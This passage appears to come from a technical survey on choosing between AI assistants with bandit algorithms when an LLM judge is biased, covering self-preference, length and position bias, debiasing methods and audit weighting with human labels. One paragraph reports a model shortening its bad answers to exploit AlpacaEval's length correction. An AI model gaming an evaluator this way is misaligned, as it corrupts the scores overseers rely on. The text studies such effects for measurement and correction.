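A constant bias is a different problem, because it shifts every score a little and leaves no outliers. Even when only some scores are wrong, the model tolerates few errors between close candidates. Basu and colleagues show that the difficulty depends on a corrupted gap,

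gap × (1 − ε) − 2 × ε × σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the honest scores. With a gap of 0.04 and a σ of 0.2, this is positive only if ε is below about 9%. Pass-or-fail scores vary more, with a σ of about 0.47 for B, so the limit falls to about 4%. To raise B's pass rate from 66% to 74%, a judge that replaces randomly chosen verdicts with a pass would have to replace about 24% of them. Huber's estimator can't single out these verdicts, since a wrong pass is the same number as a right one.

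### Misleading comments in CUPID

*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) presents CUPID, a system that matches a user to a language model using pairwise feedback and a second signal that may be misleading. In each round, the user compares two models and can comment on what to change, for example by asking for a cheaper model. Another language model marks the candidates that fit the comment, and CUPID adds a bonus to their upper confidence bounds.

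Let κ be the bonus of the best candidate minus the largest bonus of any other. In the simplest version of the analysis, where the user's objectives are known, Nguyen and colleagues bound the regret in each round by

max{ 0, 2 × margin − κ },

where the margin belongs to the candidate that CUPID picks. A helpful comment makes κ positive and lowers the bound. A misleading one makes κ negative and raises the bound by the same amount, much as the largest excess bias does in the inequality for judge scores.

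Nguyen and colleagues describe the harm from misleading comments as only additive. That is correct for each round, but if the comments always favour the wrong model by 0.08, the bound grows by 0.08 × T over T rounds. This adds 0.8 over a ten-round session, which may not matter much to a single user, but 800 over 10,000 rounds.

Another experiment tested CUPID with adversarial, unchanging and meaningless comments, using 37 models and ten rounds of mathematics problems. CUPID's final choice of model scored about 79 out of 100, compared with 72 for an ε-greedy method, which usually picks the current leader but sometimes picks a model at random, and 59 for a method based on the LMArena rankings. The experiment varied the comments, whereas a judge that favours one candidate would bias the pairwise verdicts from which CUPID learns the models' utilities. The regret analysis doesn't cover that bias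 because it assumes that those utilities lie within their confidence bounds.

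## When can a bias be learned from the biased feedback alone?

The theorem of Ao and colleagues allows any bias, so no algorithm can tell world 1 from world 2 by the judge's scores. An assumption about the form of the bias can rule out one of the worlds. If the company knew that its judge adds the same amount to both assistants' scores, world 1 would be impossible, because in world 1 the judge adds 0.08 to B's score and nothing to A's. Several bandit papers make less restrictive assumptions and prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. These guarantees hold only when the assumptions do, and most of the assumptions don't fit a judge that favours its own answers.

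### Leniency that both candidates share

Constant leniency doesn't change the ranking of the candidates, but leniency that varies over time can. Suppose assistants A and B would average 0.70 and 0.66 under an unbiased judge, but the actual judge adds 0.10 to every answer to a billing question. Billing questions make up all of the second half of the run and none of the first. If A answers 80% of its requests in the first half and B answers 80% of its requests in the second, A averages 0.70 + 0.02 = 0.72 and B averages 0.66 + 0.08 = 0.74. B ranks higher even though the judge applies the same bonus to both assistants.

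*Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (Kirschner and Krause, 2021) removes this kind of bias by comparing candidates directly. In its model, the observed score in each round is the true score plus a disturbance b plus noise. The disturbance can change every round and depend on everything that happened before, but not on the candidate the algorithm picks in the current round.

If the company can send the same request to both assistants, it subtracts one score from the other. On a billing question, the expected difference is (0.70 + 0.10) − (0.66 + 0.10) = 0.04, which is A's true lead. If only one assistant can answer, the algorithm tosses a coin to choose between them, doubles the score it receives, and gives it a minus sign if B answered. The expected result is

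½ × 2(0.70 + b) − ½ × 2(0.66 + b) = 0.04,

so b cancels here too. This version is noisier, because a score near 0.7 turns into +1.4 or −1.4 when the true difference is 0.04. Subtracting 0.7 from every score first removes most of the extra noise.

The algorithm of Kirschner and Krause learns only from such differences. In each round it finds the current leader and, for every challenger, weighs the expected loss from a comparison against the information it would give. It runs the best comparison with a calculated probability and otherwise uses the leader. If true scores are a linear function of d features and the disturbance never exceeds C, the regret with the coin-toss method is of order (C + σ) × d × √T, up to logarithms, where σ is the noise level. The regret grows with d and T at the same rate as it would without bias. Leniency in every round makes the corruption bounds grow in proportion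 to T, but here it changes only the constant, because the disturbance can't depend on which candidate is chosen.

In simulations with 20 options, an ordinary upper-confidence-bound rule did best with no disturbance. When the scores drifted down by 0.1 per round without limit, only the version that subtracts one score from another had regret that grew more slowly than the number of rounds. Its regret bound depends on how much the disturbance changes between two consecutive scores, not on its size.

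Self-preference doesn't cancel, because it depends on which assistant wrote the answer. If the judge adds 0.08 to B's answers on top of its leniency on billing questions, the expected difference between A's score and B's is (0.70 + 0.10) − (0.66 + 0.10 + 0.08) = −0.04, so B scores higher on average. Verbosity bias also doesn't cancel if B writes longer answers than A.

### A bias that grows with past selections

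Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann (2025), in *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback*, study a bias that depends on the algorithm's own choices. Their example is hiring, where interviewers favour people like themselves and the people they hire later join the hiring committee. A language-model judge might behave similarly if the company kept adding winning answers to its prompt as examples of good work. In the model, the expected score of candidate i is

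μ(i) × f(share of past selections that went to i),

where f is an unknown function that never decreases as the share grows. The shares also include the make-up of the committee at the start.

When f is the share itself, equal shares give A an expected score of 0.35 and B an expected score of 0.33. Once B has more than 51.5% of past selections, its expected score is higher than A's, so an upper-confidence-bound rule picks it more often, and its score rises further. Faw and colleagues prove that this rule can have regret proportional to T, and in their simulations EXP3 also often settled on the worse candidate. Knowing f exactly is of limited help, because correcting the score of a candidate with 1% of past selections means multiplying it by 100, which multiplies the variance by 10,000.

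Elimination in phases avoids the loop by giving all the remaining candidates equal numbers of plays:

1. The algorithm plays the remaining candidates in turn, each of them about log T / ε² times, where ε is ½ in the first phase.
2. It averages each candidate's scores from this phase only.
3. It drops every candidate whose average is more than ε below the highest, halves ε and starts the next phase.

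Taking turns keeps the shares almost equal, and the growing number of plays dilutes any imbalance at the start. If W(i) is the average value of f for candidate i during a phase, the best candidate's expected lead over i is

(μ(best) − μ(i)) × W(best) + μ(i) × (W(best) − W(i)).

The first term always has the right sign. The second is the error from unequal shares. In a long enough run, this error shrinks in proportion to ε², so it is soon too small to affect a decision made with threshold ε.

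For K candidates, the regret is of order f(1/(15K))⁻² times the sum of log T / gap over the losing candidates. Without bias, it would be just the sum. The extra factor grows like K² if f is the share itself, but is at most 4 if f always lies between ½ and 1. Faw and colleagues prove a lower bound with nearly the same factor. Even an algorithm that knows f can't do much better, because the scores of rarely chosen candidates still carry little information. The algorithm also has to know the number of rounds in advance. The usual workaround, restarting with a longer run each time, fails because the scores depend on the whole history.

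The method assumes that candidates with equal shares have equal weights. But in the running example, the judge multiplies B's score by 0.74/0.66, or about 1.12, however often the algorithm has picked B. Picking the candidates in turn would stop a feedback loop from adding to this preference, but the algorithm would still eliminate A.

### Evaluators that are equally reliable on every pair

With pairwise feedback, an algorithm can also estimate how reliable each judge is. Tang, Zhou and Huang (2025), in *Tackling Biased Evaluators in Dueling Bandits*, assume that each evaluator agrees with the true outcome of a comparison with some probability η, which is the same for every pair of candidates. This is the earlier model of flipped verdicts, with a flip rate of 1 − η. If one candidate truly beats another with probability p, the evaluator reports a win with probability

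½ + ½(2η − 1)(2p − 1).

If η is known, the algorithm can solve this for p. When η is 0.8, a reported win rate of 51.2% means a true win rate of 52%. When η is 0.2, a reported win rate of 48.8% also means a true win rate of 52%, so an evaluator that is wrong 80% of the time is as informative as one that is right 80% of the time. The algorithm combines the verdicts of all evaluators, giving the most weight to those whose η is furthest from ½. It then adds a margin for uncertainty to each win rate and picks the two candidates with the highest average win rates against the others.

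For a fixed set of evaluators, the regret is of order √(T log T) / Γ, where Γ is the average of (2η − 1)². Γ is 1 for unbiased evaluators. If η is 0.8 throughout, Γ is 0.36. The bound is then about 2.8 times as high as for unbiased evaluators, but it grows with T at the same rate.

When η is unknown, the algorithm alternates between estimating the win rates with η held fixed and estimating η with the win rates held fixed. A penalty keeps η from changing too much in one step. The regret bound gains a term for the rounds in which the estimated margins are less reliable than they would be if η were known. Average regret is guaranteed to go to zero only if that term also shrinks. Tang and colleagues report up to 86.9% less regret than the baselines in experiments, with larger gains when the evaluators were more biased and the candidates more alike.

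The verdicts depend only on the product (2η − 1)(2p − 1), so the company cannot tell from them whether its judges are right 80% of the time and A wins 52% of comparisons, or its judges are right 20% of the time and A wins 48%. It therefore has to assume that its judges are right more often than not. With a single judge, that assumption is enough for a simple count of wins to rank the candidates correctly in the long run, without any estimate of η.

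Estimating η matters when judges of different quality see different pairs. Suppose A truly beats a third assistant, C, in 60% of comparisons, and B beats C in 55%. A judge with an η of 0.6 comparing A with C reports that A wins 52% of the time, while a judge with an η of 0.95 comparing B with C reports that B wins 54.5%. B then looks stronger than A against C only because it had the better judge.

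Random flips are equally likely whichever candidate deserves to win, but a judge that favours its own output is wrong more often when the other candidate deserves to win. Suppose A should win 52% of comparisons against B, the judge's own output, and the judge recognises all of B's wins but misses 15% of A's. The judge then reports that A wins 44.2% of comparisons. For any η above ½, the algorithm's estimate of A's true win rate is below 50%.

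### A fixed offset for a known group

Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, allow a bias that favours some candidates over others. Each candidate belongs to one of two known groups, and the evaluator adds a fixed amount ω to the scores of one group and subtracts it from the scores of the other. For a language-model judge, the groups could be models from its own family and all other models. The true score must be the same linear function of features in both groups, and the algorithm must know those features.

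For example, suppose that an assistant's true score rises in a straight line with its model's result on a public benchmark. The models' benchmark results are 0.70 for A, 0.62 for B and 0.50 for C, a weaker assistant in the same group as A. The judge's average scores are 0.70 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.60 for C. Because A and C are in the same group, their scores can be compared directly, and a difference of 0.20 on the benchmark corresponds to 0.10 in true score. B should therefore score 0.66, and the algorithm attributes the extra 0.08 from the judge to bias.

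The calculation needs C because comparing only A and B can't separate the part of their difference that comes from the benchmark result from the part that comes from the group. The algorithm therefore has to keep playing C, even though C can't be the best and loses 0.10 per round. Ordinary algorithms stop playing such candidates early, and Gaucher and colleagues point out that their regret can then grow in proportion to T.

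Their own algorithm, Fair Phased Elimination, also works in phases and halves the permitted error each time:

1. Within each group, it plays the remaining candidates and drops those that are clearly worse than the group's leader. The offset is the same for the whole group, so it doesn't affect this comparison.
2. It estimates the offset from a separate set of plays, which can include candidates it has already dropped. It chooses the mix of candidates that gives the required accuracy at the lowest estimated loss.
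3. It corrects the scores and compares the two leaders. If one is clearly ahead, it drops the other group.
4. If a more accurate estimate of the offset would cost too much, it stops estimating and plays the best remaining candidate until the end.

The worst-case regret over T rounds is of order κ^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to logarithms, where κ measures how hard the offset is to estimate. An unbiased linear bandit with d features has regret of order d√T. The exponent ⅔ comes from choosing when to stop estimating the offset. Estimating it to within ε takes about κ/ε² rounds, and the loss in each of those rounds can be large however small ε is. If the algorithm then stops estimating, it may lose up to about ε in each remaining round. The total, κ/ε² + εT, is lowest when ε is about (κ/T)^(1/3), which makes both terms about κ^(1/3) × T^(2/3). In an ordinary bandit, telling apart two candidates that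 differ by ε also takes about 1/ε² rounds, but each of these loses only ε, which leads to √T.

Gaucher and colleagues prove that for some sets of candidates, no algorithm can do better than κ^(1/3) × T^(2/3) / (8e). In the example, κ is 1, its smallest possible value, because B's benchmark result lies between those of A and C. If B's result were 0.90, the algorithm would have to extrapolate from A and C, κ would be 4, and the bound would be about 1.6 times as high.

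The regret can be much lower when the groups differ clearly in quality. With fixed gaps, it grows like log T multiplied by the larger of d/Δ and κ(Δ)/D². Here Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate and any other, D is the gap between the leaders of the two groups, and κ(Δ) is the loss from estimating the offset to a set accuracy. If all the good candidates are in one group, the first term is larger and the bias adds little. Neither term depends on the size of the offset, so correcting an offset of 0.8 adds no more regret than correcting one of 0.08.

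For a judge, the doubtful assumption is that the features predict quality equally well in both groups. If models from the judge's family are 0.08 better at customer support than their benchmark results suggest, the judge's scores are the same as if it favored them by 0.08, and the algorithm removes a real advantage. The offset may also vary between models. If the judge is too lenient on its own family's wrong answers, a model that makes fewer mistakes gains less from the bias.

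The bias also can't be learned under this model if each candidate has its own quality parameter, as in an ordinary bandit. With ten candidates, there are eleven unknowns (ten quality parameters and the offset), and ten average scores aren't enough to determine them.

### Can a length penalty be learned?

Verbosity bias looks easier to estimate than self-preference, because the company can measure the length of every answer. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, test the obvious approach, which is to add length to a model of pairwise verdicts. Write θ for an item's quality, x for its length and c for the judge's preference for length. The log-odds that the judge prefers item 1 to item 2 are

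θ₁ − θ₂ + c(x₁ − x₂) + κ,

where κ now stands for the judge's preference for whichever answer comes first. If c falls by any amount δ and every θ rises by δx, all the probabilities stay the same. Suppose B's items are long (x = 1), A's are short (x = 0), and B is ahead by 0.2 once the effect of position is removed. B could be better by 0.2 with no length bias, or A could be better by 0.1 with a length bias of 0.3. The verdicts fit both explanations equally well. Only κ is identifiable, because the judge can see the same pair in both orders.

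Xu and colleagues confirmed this with four open-weight judges and 48 pools of answers. When they moved c up or down by as much as 1 and refitted the qualities, the fit was exactly as good in every pool, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

Software will still return an estimate of c if the model includes a prior, but the estimate comes from the prior's assumption that quality and length are uncorrelated. Apart from some shrinkage towards zero, it equals the slope of apparent quality on length, so the model treats the whole advantage of longer answers as bias. (Removing the length trend by ordinary regression gave the same accuracy in their tests.)

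To see when the assumption works, Xu and colleagues built pools of 30 answers from true and false statements. They added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some answers, regardless of accuracy, and measured what share of the five fully correct answers they could recover from each judge's verdicts. They also applied the correction to SummEval, a set of summaries with human ratings, and to Nectar, a set of answers ranked by GPT-4. In both datasets, longer texts tend to have better reference ratings.

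| Test | Length related to quality? | Share of top answers found, uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, constructed answers | No | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B, constructed answers | No | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, constructed answers | No | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| SummEval | Yes | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | Yes | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The correction helped the two small judges a lot where the assumption was true by design. Most of the stronger judges found all five answers without it. Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly preferred the shorter versions, and the correction did some harm in its case. In simulations, the correction did harm once the correlation between length and quality exceeded a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the set-up. The support company would need to know that correlation for its own assistants, and it can't learn it from the judge's verdicts.

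The company can replace the assumption about the correlation by having the judge compare a short and a long version of the same content. Both versions have the same θ, so the log-odds reduce to c plus the position effect. With 40 such pairs in a pool, some values of c fit the verdicts clearly better than others, and the log-likelihood had a range of 172.7, compared with zero for unpaired answers. But the company has to assume that the added words make no difference to a customer. It also has to add the right kind of words, since GPT-4o mini preferred answers with elaborate clauses in every test pair but penalised obvious filler.

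Xu and colleagues note that their formula can use an indicator for the judge's own model family instead of length, and the same ambiguity then applies to self-preference. Showing one text under two author labels, as Chae and colleagues did, isolates the effect of the label. Isolating a preference for the judge's own writing requires answers from the judge's model and another model that some outside standard has shown to be equally good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures self-preference by subtracting reference judgments from the judge's scores. Spiliopoulou and colleagues control for human ratings, and warn that simply replacing those ratings with another language model's scores would make the regression circular.

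## Can the judge's scores be corrected without human labels?

A company can try to remove a bias without human labels before the score reaches the selection algorithm. It can show the judge the answers in both orders, hide who wrote them, change the judge's instructions or adjust the verdicts afterwards. These corrections work well against position bias but only partly against self-preference, and some introduce new biases.

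### Swapping the order

Suppose A should win 52% of its comparisons with B, and the first place adds 0.19 to an answer's chance of winning, about as much as for Qwen 3 8B. A then wins 71% of comparisons when it comes first and 33% when it comes second. The average is

½ × (0.52 + 0.19) + ½ × (0.52 − 0.19) = 0.52,

so the order effect cancels. Self-preference doesn't cancel, because B benefits from it in both places. If it takes 0.05 off A's chance of winning, the average is 0.47.

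When the two verdicts contradict each other, Soumik records a tie, while Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, discard the pair. Suppose A wins 30 of 100 pairs in both orders, B wins 26 in both orders, and the other 44 are contradictory. If a tie counts as half a win, A's win rate is 52%. If the company discards the contradictory pairs, A's win rate is 30/56, or about 54%. Discarding never changes which of two candidates leads, but it exaggerates the lead. With three or more candidates, it can change the ranking, because some pairs of candidates produce more contradictions than others.

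Swapping doubles the number of judge calls. Choosing the order at random gives the same expected win rate with one call per pair, so a company with plenty of requests may not need to swap.

### Setting the length difference to zero

The best-known correction for length comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. The log-odds that the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x are

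(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(length difference / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x.

Here θ is a model's general quality as rated by the judge, φ is the effect of length, and s is the standard deviation of the length difference between the two answers. Because tanh levels off, very long answers gain little from becoming even longer. The last term accounts for instructions that are harder for one model than for the other.

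After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length difference to zero, which removes the middle term because tanh(0) is zero. They convert the remaining terms into a probability for each instruction and average the results. The average estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if both answers were equally long.

For example, suppose B wins 55% of its comparisons with A, which is 0.20 in log-odds, and B's answers are longer by one standard deviation. If φ is 0.4, length accounts for 0.4 × tanh(1), or about 0.30. Subtracting this leaves log-odds of −0.10, so B's corrected win rate is about 47% and A ranks higher.

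The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to influence through answer length. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be either concise or detailed, its win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the correction and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the evidence for that improvement was weak (p = 0.07).

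The length correction also created a new way to cheat. A model can cut its bad answers down to a few characters, and the regression then attributes their defeats to length. This raised one corrected win rate to 25.9%, compared with 3.7% uncorrected. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%.

A more basic objection is that longer answers can be better. If a model answers best on the instructions where its answer is relatively long, φ includes some real quality, which the correction removes.

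Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* that length affects win rates mainly because longer answers contain more information. They gave GPT-4 three instructions about how to answer and compared its win rates with those from human reviewers.

| Instruction to GPT-4 | Human reviewers | Judge, uncorrected | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
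| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

The correction moved the judge away from the human verdicts in all three cases. This is consistent with the better correlation with Chatbot Arena, which concerns a ranking of many models. Here, the answers came from one model and differed in both length and content, as they might under two different prompts for a support assistant.

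Hu and colleagues propose comparing each answer with a reference answer of similar length. The judge's win rates then came within about one percentage point of the human ones. But the reference answers had changed for the humans too, and the win rate they gave concise answers rose from 10.8% to 29.6%. If A writes short answers and B writes long ones, the company needs to know which of those answers its customers prefer, and it can't learn that by matching the lengths.

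Recent work still uses the regression, for example *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Newer results suggest that it often removes too much of the length effect. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests speech models, language-model judges had a length preference of 17.3%, compared with 12.9% for human judges. If the human preference is legitimate, only the 4.4-point difference is bias, and setting the length effect to zero removes about four times that much.

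Correcting for length is safer when the judge has a strong length bias. Xu and colleagues found that the correction became harmful when the correlation between length and quality reached 0.22, but this threshold rose to 0.60 when the judge's length bias was six times as strong. The correction doesn't remove self-preference, however. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that controlling for length hardly changed the self-bias they measured.

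### Rewording the judge's own answers

Leaving model names out of the prompt prevents bias from author labels, but a judge may still recognise its own writing. Mahbub and Feng tried to prevent this by changing a few words of it. Each model answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and briefly explained its answers. Judges then compared pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own answer in 73% of these pairs, although that answer was correct in only 66%.

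A judge's preference for its own answer is harmful when that answer is wrong and the other is right. Across these cases, the preference had a correlation of 0.63 with the judge recognising the answer as its own. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms. Human annotators found no difference in quality between the original and edited versions.

The judges then chose the right answer modestly more often. In the harmful cases, the accuracy of four additional judges rose by 3.2 to 6.7 percentage points. Kimi K2 went from 28.8% to 32.2%, so it still chose its own wrong answer about 68% of the time. Some of those choices may reflect the difficulty of the question. Roytburg and colleagues control for this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer, but Mahbub and Feng didn't.

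Reduced recognition may not explain the whole gain either. Mistral Small 24B improved the most, but it recognised its own answers only 8.3% of the time before the edit and 7.1% afterwards.

Editing the judge's answer can also make the judge reject it when it is right. Counting both right and wrong answers, accuracy rose for six of nine judges and fell for the other three, with DeepSeek-V3 falling the most, by 2.8%.

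More thorough rewording made self-preference worse. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judge then recognised its own answer more often, and chose it more often when that answer was wrong. They argue that without a difference in style, the judge chooses the answer it agrees with. Hiding authorship therefore can't correct a mistake that the judge makes both when writing and when judging.

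### Comparing answers on five qualities

Another approach is to change the judge's instructions. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ask the judge to compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before choosing a winner. This is meant to make the judge less likely to favor an answer for its familiar style than if it made a single general comparison.

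They tested the new prompt on four judges with strong self-preference, using pairs of answers that two other language models had scored almost equally. They measured bias as how often the judge picked its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it picked another model's answer in both orders. The new prompt reduced this bias by 31.5% on average.

Most of that reduction came from one judge, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, from 0.307 to about 0.09, so the other three averaged a reduction of less than 20%. Asking the judges to explain their reasoning first sometimes increased the bias slightly.

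It isn't clear why the new prompt helped. Yang and colleagues describe the final verdict as a majority vote over the five comparisons, but in their published prompt they tell the judge to output only one letter, based on overall quality. The output therefore doesn't include the five verdicts, so nobody can check that the judge reached them.

The direction of the bias also varied. Of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues measured, eight clearly favoured their own answers and nine clearly favoured other models' answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative value, −0.229. If a judge already scores its own model's answers too low, subtracting a fixed amount from those scores would make the error larger.

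### Which corrections helped which judges?

Soumik's April 2026 comparison covers nine strategies and five judges. It uses 400 pairs of answers from MT-Bench with human preferences, 200 pairs from LLMBar, and 375 pairs built to isolate particular biases. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference labels. "Combined" means the judge scores five criteria and reasons step by step, with the answers shown in both orders.

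| Judge | Test | No correction | Order swap | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MT-Bench | 58.0 | 58.8 | 65.2 | 69.5 |
| | LLMBar | 74.0 | 70.0 | 87.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MT-Bench | 63.5 | 68.2 | 65.5 | 71.0 |
| | LLMBar | 80.0 | 78.5 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.0 | 69.5 |
| | LLMBar | 66.5 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 53.5 |
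| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 65.0 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| | LLMBar | 73.4 | 62.3 | 76.4 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MT-Bench | 66.0 | 66.7 | 66.2 | 65.5 |
| | LLMBar | 83.5 | 76.0 | 83.5 | 76.5 |

The combined strategy helped Claude, Flash and Llama on MT-Bench, but made little difference to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Step-by-step reasoning was the safest choice because it never lowered agreement on either test. The experiment could not reliably detect changes smaller than about four to five points on MT-Bench, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. It also tested only judges from 2025 or earlier.

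Swapping the order of the answers lowered every judge's agreement on LLMBar, partly because of how Soumik scores ties. When a judge's two verdicts contradict each other, Soumik counts them as a tie, which is always wrong on LLMBar because one answer is always better. On MT-Bench, where the human label is a tie in 24% of cases, the same rule often turns a wrong verdict into a right one. A selection algorithm that counts a tie as half a win would lose less than the LLMBar figures suggest.

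Higher agreement didn't always mean less bias. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement on MT-Bench by 11.5 points, but raised its bias towards Markdown formatting from 0.68 to 0.73. The same strategy turned Claude's slight preference for shorter answers (−0.12) into one for padded answers (+0.14), and moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude's formatting bias to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60, but made GPT-4o favour padding. If B's answers are longer than A's, a company could therefore end up with a more accurate judge that favours B more.

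No strategy reduced verbosity bias in all five judges. Because the bias differs between model families, a fixed length penalty could help with the Gemini and Llama judges, which favour padding, but would increase the error with uncorrected Claude Sonnet 4.

Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before the judge sees them, but didn't test this. As with length, uniform formatting could remove a real advantage. The formatting bias was strongest on technical and factual questions, where headings and lists may well help the reader, and weakest on creative writing.

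### The effect of leftover bias

In the running example, a correction restores the right order only if it cuts B's offset from 0.08 to less than A's true lead of 0.04. If the reductions that Yang and colleagues report applied here, their average of 31.5% would leave an offset of about 0.055, which is still too large, while their best result of 69.9% would leave about 0.024, which is small enough.

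The next table shows the approximate loss in true score when the company uses the textbook upper-confidence-bound rule, assuming the judge's averages are exact and the rule keeps the two candidates' sums equal.

| B's remaining offset | B's average judge score (A has 0.70) | True regret after 10,000 rounds | True regret after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.74 | 307 | 39,460 |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 232 | 35,450 |
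| 0.03 | 0.69 | 168 | 4,550 |
| 0 | 0.66 | 93 | 540 |

Over 10,000 rounds, a partial correction helps even if B still scores higher, because the algorithm can hardly separate candidates whose judge scores differ by 0.01, so it divides its rounds more evenly. Over a million rounds, which candidate scores higher matters far more, and leaving a bias of 0.05 instead of 0.03 makes the regret almost eight times as large.

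The company can see how far a correction moves B's score, but not how much bias remains. Suppose rewording lowers B's average from 0.74 to 0.69. If B's true score is 0.66, the rewording removed most of the bias and A is the right choice. If B's true score is 0.74, the original average was correct and the rewording made good answers look worse. If B's average instead falls only to 0.71, its true score could still be 0.66, with 0.05 of bias left, or it could be 0.71, with no bias left and B the better assistant.

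More corrections wouldn't settle the question, because the judge could respond identically to every swap, synonym and new prompt even if human reviewers' opinion of B were different. Comparing the corrected scores with another model's scores doesn't settle it either, since that model may overrate the same answers. Yang and colleagues' results have the same limitation, because they used two language models to decide which answers were equally good.

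## How can a few human labels make the selection reliable?

If a reviewer scores a random sample of B's answers, the company can adjust B's average by the average difference between the judge's scores and the reviewer's. Suppose the judge's scores for B average 0.74, and the judge scores the sampled answers 0.08 higher on average than the reviewer does. The corrected average is 0.66. Statisticians call this a prediction-powered estimate, because it averages many predictions (here the judge's scores) and corrects the result with a small number of human labels.

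However, a company with few reviewers may prefer to audit the answers on which the judge seems unreliable instead of a random sample. The plain average of the audited differences is then biased.

### Weighting each audit

Ao and colleagues solve this by weighting each audit. Write F for the judge's score of an answer, Y for the score a reviewer would give it, and q for the probability that the company audits it. Let A be 1 if the audit happens and 0 otherwise. The answer's corrected score is

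F + (A / q) × (Y − F),

and the estimate for a candidate is the average corrected score over all its answers, audited or not.

Take an answer that the judge scores 0.8 and a reviewer would score 0.5, with an audit probability of 0.1. Nine times out of ten there is no audit, and the corrected score stays at 0.8. Otherwise, it is 0.8 + 10 × (0.5 − 0.8) = −2.2. The expected value is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−2.2) = 0.5,

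which is the reviewer's score. The same happens for any positive q, since dividing by q makes up for the audits that don't take place. A corrected score of −2.2 means nothing by itself, and only the average is useful.

The audit decision may depend on anything known before the review, including the request, the answer, the judge's score and all earlier results, but not on what the reviewer would say. The company also has to record q for every answer when it decides whether to audit it. If reviewers skip cases they find difficult without reporting it, the recorded probabilities are wrong, which makes the correction wrong too.

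Corrected scores are right on average, as the bandit proofs assume. This holds even if the judge changes during the run, because each audit compares the reviewer's score with the score the judge gave that same answer. Detecting a change in the judge is a separate problem, for which an anchor set is useful. However, correction makes the range of scores much wider. With an audit probability of 0.1, corrected scores can lie anywhere between −9 and 10, so a textbook upper-confidence-bound rule would need margins 19 times as wide.

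### Two ways to get the wrong average

A company that ignores the judge and averages only the reviewer's scores can pick the wrong candidate, however many answers it audits. Ao and colleagues construct such a case, in which the judge's scores for both candidates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The company audits every answer that the judge scores above 0.5 and, say, 10% of the others. For the first candidate, the reviewer always agrees with the judge. For the second, the reviewer gives a 1 to every answer that the judge scores at 0.5 or below, and scores the others at 1 minus the judge's score.

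| | Reviewer's average, high judge scores | Reviewer's average, low judge scores | True score | Average of audited answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.70 |
| Second candidate | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.32 |

Out of 1,000 answers from each candidate, the company audits about 500 with high judge scores and 50 with low scores, so the high-scoring answers dominate the average. Weighting each of the 50 by ten makes them count as the 500 low-scoring answers they represent, and the estimates return to 0.500 and 0.625.

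The other mistake is never to audit some kinds of answer. Suppose the judge overrates B by 0.40 on billing questions, which make up a fifth of requests, and has no bias toward B on other questions. Its average bias is then 0.08. If the company never audits billing questions, the judge and the reviewer will agree on average in its audits, and B's estimate will stay at 0.74. Weighting can't fix this, because there are no billing audits to weight. Ao and colleagues therefore require a floor, a minimum audit probability for every answer. An average audit rate of 10% across the company doesn't meet this requirement if some group of answers is never audited.

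### How many audits do A and B need?

A's true lead over B is 0.04, so a standard error of 0.02 on the difference between them puts the lead two standard errors above zero. Suppose the company audits each answer with probability 0.1, and the mean squared difference between judge and reviewer is 0.09. If both give only pass or fail, they disagree on 9% of answers. The correction term for one answer then has a variance of about 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.9. The variance of the difference between two averages of n answers is 1.8/n, which equals 0.02² when n is 4,500. The company would therefore need about 4,500 scored answers per candidate, with about 450 of them audited.

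That counts only the correction term. With a constant audit probability, the full variance of a corrected score is

variance of the true scores + (1/q − 1) × mean squared judge error.

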